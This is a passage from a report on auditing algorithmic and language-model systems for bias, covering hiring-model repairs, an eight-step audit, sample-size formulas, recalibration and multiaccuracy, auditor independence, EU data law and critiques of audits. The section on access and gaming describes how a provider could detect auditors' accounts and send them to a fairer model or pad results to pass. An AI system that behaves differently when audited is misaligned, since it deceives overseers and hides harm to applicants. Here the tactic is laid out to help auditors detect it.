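These triggers would still miss some changes. Between September and October 2026, the elite advantage given by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from roughly €37,000 to roughly €71,000, although the version recorded in its responses stayed the same. Facchini repeated the test only once and cannot tell whether this was a lasting change or noise. A customer could find out by running a small, fixed set of paired applications every week or month, and ordering a full audit if the results move outside their usual range.

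Facchini also recommends auditing a provider's successive models as a class. Such an audit would have correctly predicted that newer models would favour elite graduates, but not by how much, which matters because an employer is responsible for the effect of the model it uses.

### Repairs open to a customer

The easiest fix is to tell the model to ignore race and gender. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that such instructions failed once the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture or an order to accept only the top 10%. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups in models from 2024 and 2025. Asking the model for reasons is no more reliable. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models with and without a request for a short explanation.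 The average gap between groups was slightly larger with explanations, though some models improved. An employer may still find an instruction that helps, but needs to test it with the full prompt used in practice.

Hiding names removes only the most obvious cue to an applicant's ethnicity and gender. Tan and colleagues tested models on nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore. The résumés differed in languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities. Models could identify both almost perfectly, and generally ranked résumés with Chinese or white markers above those with Malay or Indian ones. Languages revealed ethnicity, while hobbies and activities were the strongest cues to gender. When the researchers removed all four kinds of detail, the model they examined had little success inferring ethnicity or gender.

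That result is better for redaction than it first appears, provided the employer removes whole sections and the job does not require a particular language. But the researchers deliberately chose stereotyped details and kept everything else neutral. On a real résumé, a school or an employer can also suggest the applicant's group, and removing it may remove evidence of ability. Barach found the same limit in the census and COMPAS data. Correcting for the known cues raised the impact ratio substantially, but not to parity, because the remaining qualifications were still correlated with group.

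Human review is the usual safeguard, but the evidence that it works is poor. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that favoured some races. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, people chose candidates from each group at equal rates, according to *BiasLab* (2026). The reviewers passed the AI's bias on, much as doctors mostly followed the care-management score. Auditors could at least measure how much a model sways reviewers by having them judge some applications before they see its answer.

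The last option is to switch to another model. Tan and colleagues found that neither the developer nor the size of a model predicted how evenly it treated groups, so a customer has to test each candidate model. In September 2026, the elite advantage in Facchini's test ranged from €12,966 to €75,055 across models, although the models also differed in how much they usually invested. GPT-4.1 had the smallest gap, but OpenAI plans to shut it down on 14 January 2027.

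An organisation that runs an open-weight model itself can keep the version it tested. It can also reduce bias by altering the model's internals, which customers of closed models cannot do. In the 2025 study of anti-bias instructions, neutralising the patterns inside each open model that represented race and gender brought the gaps below 2.5% in every setting tested, and usually below 1%, with little loss of performance.

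## How to design an audit: evidence, sample size and choice of repair

An employer that rents a language model cannot repair the text used to train it. Organisations in the other cases often had more control over their software, but none had complete and unbiased records to train it on.

| Case | Data defect | Reference evidence | Failure found | Repair tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care management | Cost stood in for need | Diagnoses and blood tests | Black patients sicker at the same score | New label | 84% less excess illness at equal scores |
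| Criminal risk scores | Arrests stood in for offences | None, so researchers set bounds | More false positives among Black defendants | Training for more equal error rates, in research only | Effect on true error rates unknown |
| Tax audits | Outcomes known only for audited returns | Random audits | Black taxpayers audited three to five times as often | New scoring model, fewer audits of tax credits | Effect on the racial gap unclear |
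| Welfare fraud | Caseworkers' judgements of cases they had picked | Expert re-examination, then a live pilot | More wrongful flags on non-Dutch applicants | Reweighting | Worked on earlier applications, bias reversed in the pilot |
| Hip fractures | Few unusual hips | Later scans and surgical records | Errors on abnormal bones and at a second hospital | Local threshold, exclusions proposed | No clinical test yet |
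| Police face search | True identities often unknown | Photographs of 401 known people | More false matches for Black and Asian people | Higher threshold | Police reversed it and chose a new algorithm |
| Hiring games | No job performance data for rejected applicants | Recommendations for real applicants, by job | Adverse impact in about a tenth of the jobs tested for Black applicants | Fairness test before release | Disparities remained in use |
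| Language models | Training text closed to customers | Paired applications | Preferences that changed over time | Instructions, hidden names, changes inside open models | Instructions failed in realistic prompts, internal changes worked in tests |

Nobody in these cases fixed the model by cleaning the training records. The IRS came closest when it tried to fill in missing parental records, but many fathers' details are still missing. Ordinary performance figures also showed little sign of the bias. The care-management tool predicted cost well for both groups, the fracture detector beat radiologists on average, and the hiring games passed the 0.8 rule when researchers pooled all the jobs.

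The repairs differed mainly in whether they added information. The new label in the care-management tool added information from diagnoses already in the files. Reweighting and new thresholds were cheaper because they reused information the model already had, but their effects depended heavily on where and when people used the model. Before choosing a repair, an organisation should find out whether it holds better information that the model does not use. If not, it may have to pay for random checks or new examples, or stop using the model on people for whom it works badly.

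### An audit in eight steps

The social service in the earlier example uses a model to find people in need of support, but its records miss half the need in group B. An audit of that model could go as follows.

1. State the decision and whom each error harms. A missed person goes without help, while a mistaken flag costs a caseworker a visit, so the false negative rate matters most here. In a fraud check, a mistaken flag starts an investigation of somebody innocent, and false positives matter more.
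2. Name the defect in the data. The auditor asks who recorded each label, what they meant by it and whose outcomes are missing. If people in group B rarely visit the office, the likely defect is label bias.
3. Find reference evidence or set bounds. Caseworkers visit a random sample of unflagged people in each group or, if visits cost too much, the auditor publishes the range from a sensitivity analysis.
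4. Choose the measures, groups and units before seeing any results. The unit should match the decision, so an auditor of hiring software counts by job.
5. Search for failures that nobody listed. The auditor reads the errors one by one, looks for clusters among them, and asks staff and clients what has gone wrong before.
6. Test the model in live use, with the real threshold and the staff who act on its flags.
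7. Fix in advance what result forces a change or a stop. The service might agree to stop if the model misses at least 10 percentage points more of the people in need in group B than in group A, and to enlarge the sample if the margin of error leaves this open.
8. Set a date for the next audit, and list the events that would bring it forward, such as a new model version, threshold or source of data.

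The fourth step guards against choosing a measure after seeing the results. Amsterdam's original model looked biased against non-Dutch applicants on three measures and against Dutch applicants on another, so an auditor who chose afterwards could have reported either result.

For the fifth step, auditors often neglect an obvious source, the people the system scores. In the 1940s and 1950s, US civic groups and researchers studied racial discrimination together, and residents organised some of the surveys and collected the data themselves. In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) describe how this tradition faded as social scientists turned to controlled experiments that a few researchers could run alone. The experiments were more rigorous, but most covered only a "thin slice" of the process. Of more than 100 hiring studies in one review, only 13 followed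 applicants as far as a job offer, and those showed substantial further discrimination after the interview invitation.

Vecchione and colleagues also give a good reason to test systems as people use them. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that Amazon's face recognition product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police photographs. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used a confidence threshold of 80%, when the company recommended 99% for public safety. The ACLU replied that 80% was the default setting, so many customers probably used it. Both thresholds are worth testing, but only a survey of customers could show which one they used in practice.

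The seventh step matters because people can easily explain away an unwelcome result once they have seen it. If police chiefs had decided beforehand how many correct leads they would give up to avoid a wrong match, they could have judged the forces' complaints about the higher threshold against that number.

### How many people an audit needs

Suppose a model's false positive rate is 5% in one group and 10% in another. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the test's power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the two rates are really equal. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates and p as their average, the number needed in each group is:

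n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.842 from the 80% power. With rates of 5% and 10%, n is 435.

The 435 people in each group must all be people who are not in need, since only they count towards a false positive rate. If 20% of each group is in need, the auditor has to establish the true situation of about 544 people per group to find them. To compare false negative rates of the same size, the auditor needs 435 people per group who are in need, which means checking about 2,175 per group. If one group is small, it is better to sample each group separately, because a simple random sample would need about 10,900 people to include 544 from a group that makes up 5% of the population.

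The next table shows approximately what an auditor can detect with smaller and larger groups.

| People per group for whom the outcome is false | Chance of detecting 10% against 5% | Rate detectable against 5%, with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 25% |
| 100 | 27% | 17% |
| 200 | 48% | 13% |
| 435 | 80% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 8% |

With 100 people in each group, the auditor would miss a doubled error rate almost three times in four, so a report of "no significant difference" would be nearly worthless. Publishing the gap in error rates with its margin of error is more honest. If both groups had a measured error rate of 5%, that margin would be about 6 percentage points with 100 people in each group and 2.9 points with 435.

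More comparisons require more people. An auditor who makes ten comparisons and divides the 5% significance threshold by ten, to keep false alarms rare, needs 738 people per group instead of 435. Enlarging only the bigger group helps up to a point, because even with unlimited data on that group, the auditor would need about 185 people from the smaller one to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 5%.

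Some groups are too small to provide a sample of 185 people. The auditor can combine several years of data if neither the model nor the way staff use it has changed. A council with 60 residents from some group can also check all of them. That would show how the model treated those residents, but it would not reliably show how the model would treat the next 60.

The remaining choice is who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur liken the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption, which the other side has to overturn. Auditors usually presume that groups are treated equally, and small groups rarely provide enough data to prove otherwise. An organisation could reverse the presumption and require evidence that the gap is below, say, 5 points before it uses the model on a group. This would protect small groups better, but it might deny them a useful service for lack of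 data, so the choice should depend on which error does more harm.

### Corrections made after training

An organisation that cannot retrain a model may still be able to adjust its scores. In recalibration by group, an auditor divides a labelled sample into bands of similar scores. Within each band, the auditor replaces each group's score with the share of that group's members who had the outcome. If 30% of people who score 0.3 in group A are in need, compared with 45% in group B, the score stays at 0.3 for group A and becomes 0.45 for group B. The same threshold then corresponds to the same level of need in both groups.

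Recalibration usually leaves the order of people within a group unchanged, so it cannot fix a bad ranking within that group. The organisation also has to know each person's group whenever it uses the model. Even after recalibration, the scores may be right for group B on average but too low for women in group B and too high for men.

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, address this last problem. Their method needs only a model's outputs and a fairly small labelled sample. The developer subtracts each person's label (1 or 0) from their score, then trains a simple second model to predict these errors from what is known about the person. If it succeeds, it has found a kind of person whose scores are too high or too low on average. The developer shifts those scores the other way and repeats the process until the second model can no longer predict the errors. The scores then satisfy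 this condition for every subgroup that the second model can pick out:

|E[c(x) × (f(x) − y)]| ≤ α

Here x is what is known about a person, f(x) is the score, y is the label, c(x) is 1 for members of the subgroup and 0 for everyone else, E is the average over the whole population, and α is the tolerance.

Kim and colleagues improved accuracy for groups such as Black women even when their method did not receive race or gender as inputs, presumably because other inputs were correlated with race and gender. They also proved that if the model is already accurate on a subgroup, it will remain accurate on that subgroup, provided the second model can identify it. Amsterdam's reweighting came with no such guarantee for parents.

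But the condition protects small groups much less than large ones. E is an average over everybody, so the average error within a subgroup can be as large as α divided by the subgroup's share of the population. If α is 0.01, this limit is 5 percentage points for a group that makes up 20% of the population and 50 points for one that makes up 2%.

Neither recalibration nor the multiaccuracy method can correct errors in the audit's labels. Suppose the social service has a model that flags exactly the 200 people in need in each group, but the auditor relies on records that show all 200 in group A and only 100 in group B. Recalibration would give flagged people a score of 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B. With a threshold of 0.6, the service would stop flagging anyone in group B. The multiaccuracy method would lower scores in group B because they would appear 0.1 too high on average. Either correction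 would make a perfect model worse but look like an improvement when measured against the records.

The Indian speech-recognition study shows how easily this could happen. Mishra and Gorana had set out to repeat a US study in which five companies' software had an average word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The measure is:

word error rate = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words in the human transcript

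Suppose a student says "he go to the school" and the software writes exactly that. If the human transcriber has tidied it to "he goes to school", the software is counted as having one wrong word and one extra word against a four-word transcript, an error rate of 50%. A company that adjusted its software to fit such transcripts would have taught it to rewrite what rural students said. After the researchers corrected the transcripts, the average error rate for all three companies was close to 10%, the level the industry recommends.

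Mishra and Gorana point out that there is no widely accepted standard for the quality of an audit's labels, so each auditor decides how much to spend on them. A cheap precaution is to have a second person label part of the sample without seeing the first labels, then compare how often the two disagree in each group. Both labelers can still make the same mistake. Two urban transcribers, for example, might tidy the same sentence in the same way, so at least one labeler should know the group well.

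### Access, independence and gaming

Internal auditors can intervene earliest. In 2020, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed a framework for auditing a system internally throughout its development. Cen and Alur note that the framework is meant for developers, who can see the system's inner workings. An internal team can hold back a model before it harms anyone, but the team's employer can also ignore the findings or keep them secret.

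In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) count an evaluation as an audit only if the auditors are sufficiently separate from the people who built the system. They class any auditor under contract to the company being audited as internal, even an outside firm. By that definition, the 2020 audit of pymetrics was internal, although university researchers carried it out. That classification seems useful because the company and the researchers had agreed on which questions to leave out. Auditors without a contract choose their own questions, but they often struggle to get access, and companies may retaliate against them.

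Outputs alone can show an outsider whether groups get different results, whether changing one detail changes a decision, and how often the system makes mistakes on cases where the right answer is known. They cannot show what the developers intended or whether the developers followed good practice. Cen and Alur argue that black-box tests of an AI system are guaranteed to match how it behaves in practice, whereas tests of human staff may not, because people can behave differently when they know an auditor is watching.

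That guarantee holds only if the auditor's requests reach the same system as everyone else's. A provider that recognises an auditor's account could send the auditor's requests to a fairer model or adjust the answers. Suppose a hiring tool normally recommends 20% of group A and 10% of group B. During an audit, the provider could recommend another 10% of group B at random, which would raise the impact ratio from 0.5 to 1.

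An auditor who already knows some of the right answers may notice the manipulation, because many of the extra recommendations would go to unqualified people, but a small adjustment could still pass for ordinary error. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyses when such prior knowledge protects an auditor from manipulation, and calls for continuous or adaptive audits. Auditors can make cheating harder by using ordinary customer accounts and spreading requests over time. If they can get records of real decisions, they should check whether the system treated similar people the same way outside the audit.

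### Sensitive data under EU law

Access to data also depends on the law. In the European Union, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 lets both providers and users of AI systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Users, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, may do so only if the suspected bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Sex and age do not legally count as sensitive data, so ordinary data protection rules govern their use.

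Organisations must also restrict re-use of the data, pseudonymise them (replace names with codes), control and document who sees them, and record why other data would not have been enough. The limits on sharing and retention affect how an audit should be designed. Because other parties are not allowed to access the data, an outside auditor may have to send code for the organisation to run, as the reporters did in Amsterdam. And because the organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, it should first save the totals for each group, or the next auditor will have nothing to compare with.

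The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set up practices to detect, prevent and correct harmful bias in their data, but the European Union has postponed this duty. It applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and eligibility for benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an old hiring tool whose provider never has to meet this duty.

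### Do audits make unjust systems look legitimate?

Some critics object to audits even when auditors do them well. The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, argues that audits risk strengthening the technology industry, because large companies help to shape the standards and can treat an audit as a routine expense, while governments neglect firmer limits on what those companies may do. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* describes how this could work in a single company, which hires an auditor who has a reason to pick measures that the system can pass, then uses the report to deflect further scrutiny. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe a similar risk, "bias laundering", in which a political choice about what to predict is presented to the public with the authority of an audit.

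The objection applies to parts of the hiring case. The audit that pymetrics passed did not check whether the company's games predicted job performance, and the calculations New York requires would not check this either.

Other audits have led to changes. Amsterdam gave up Smart Check after its pilot, and the IRS publicly acknowledged the disparity that researchers had found. Mishra and Gorana cite a study in which companies made their face-analysis software considerably more accurate within a year of being named in an audit. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022 and also examined audits by journalists, regulators and others. They found that only some led to accountability. Critics are right that an audit guarantees nothing, but these examples are evidence against the view that audits are only for show.

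Some of the sharpest critics of audits do not reject them. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* supports them as a flexible addition to regulation. An ICLR Blogposts article describes them as incomplete, not useless, and argues that affected communities should be able to refuse a system. To decide whether to refuse, communities would need evidence about whom the system harms. In Amsterdam, for example, neither the city nor its critics knew that reweighting had made wrongful flags more common among parents until reporters asked for the figures.

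An organisation can take the objection seriously by including the system's purpose in the audit and committing in advance to act on the result. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who controls the data and the model, who bears the burden of errors and appeals, and whether people can get a wrong decision corrected. They also want public bodies' contracts to guarantee access to change logs and independent testing. The AI Now Institute contrasts loosely defined audits with regulators' inspections, which test whether a company has broken a specific rule. A published stopping rule would make an audit more like an inspection, though a company could still ignore the rule if no regulator enforces it.

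### Few published audits in the Global South

In much of the world, outsiders hardly ever audit these systems. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, or roughly ten to fifteen by its strictest definition. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms.

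The count comes from Eticas, which carries out such audits and would benefit if more funders required them. The paper also oversimplifies the published work, reporting that three academic audits in India all found performance that was good on Western benchmarks but fell sharply for Indian faces and voices. In one of the three, the speech-recognition study, the software came close to the industry's recommended level once the researchers had corrected the transcripts. Still, the count would have to be off by a large factor to change the conclusion.

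Some audits remain secret. Eticas examined a Latin American government's child-welfare system, which uses 280 variables to score 3.9 million children. It found that the system in practice detected poverty and often scored children from populations missing from its training data. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, and nobody has released it. In Buenos Aires, a police face-recognition system was examined only after a lawsuit. The law restricted the system's use to a list of fugitives, but court-ordered experts found that officials had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on it.

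Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a lack of funding more than a lack of skill, and want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of their grants and loans. This is sensible because these funders finance many of the systems. But when Amnesty International tried to audit a system in the Indian state of Telangana that links people's records across government databases, it had the resources but could not get access. A funder's conditions would therefore have to cover access and publication as well.
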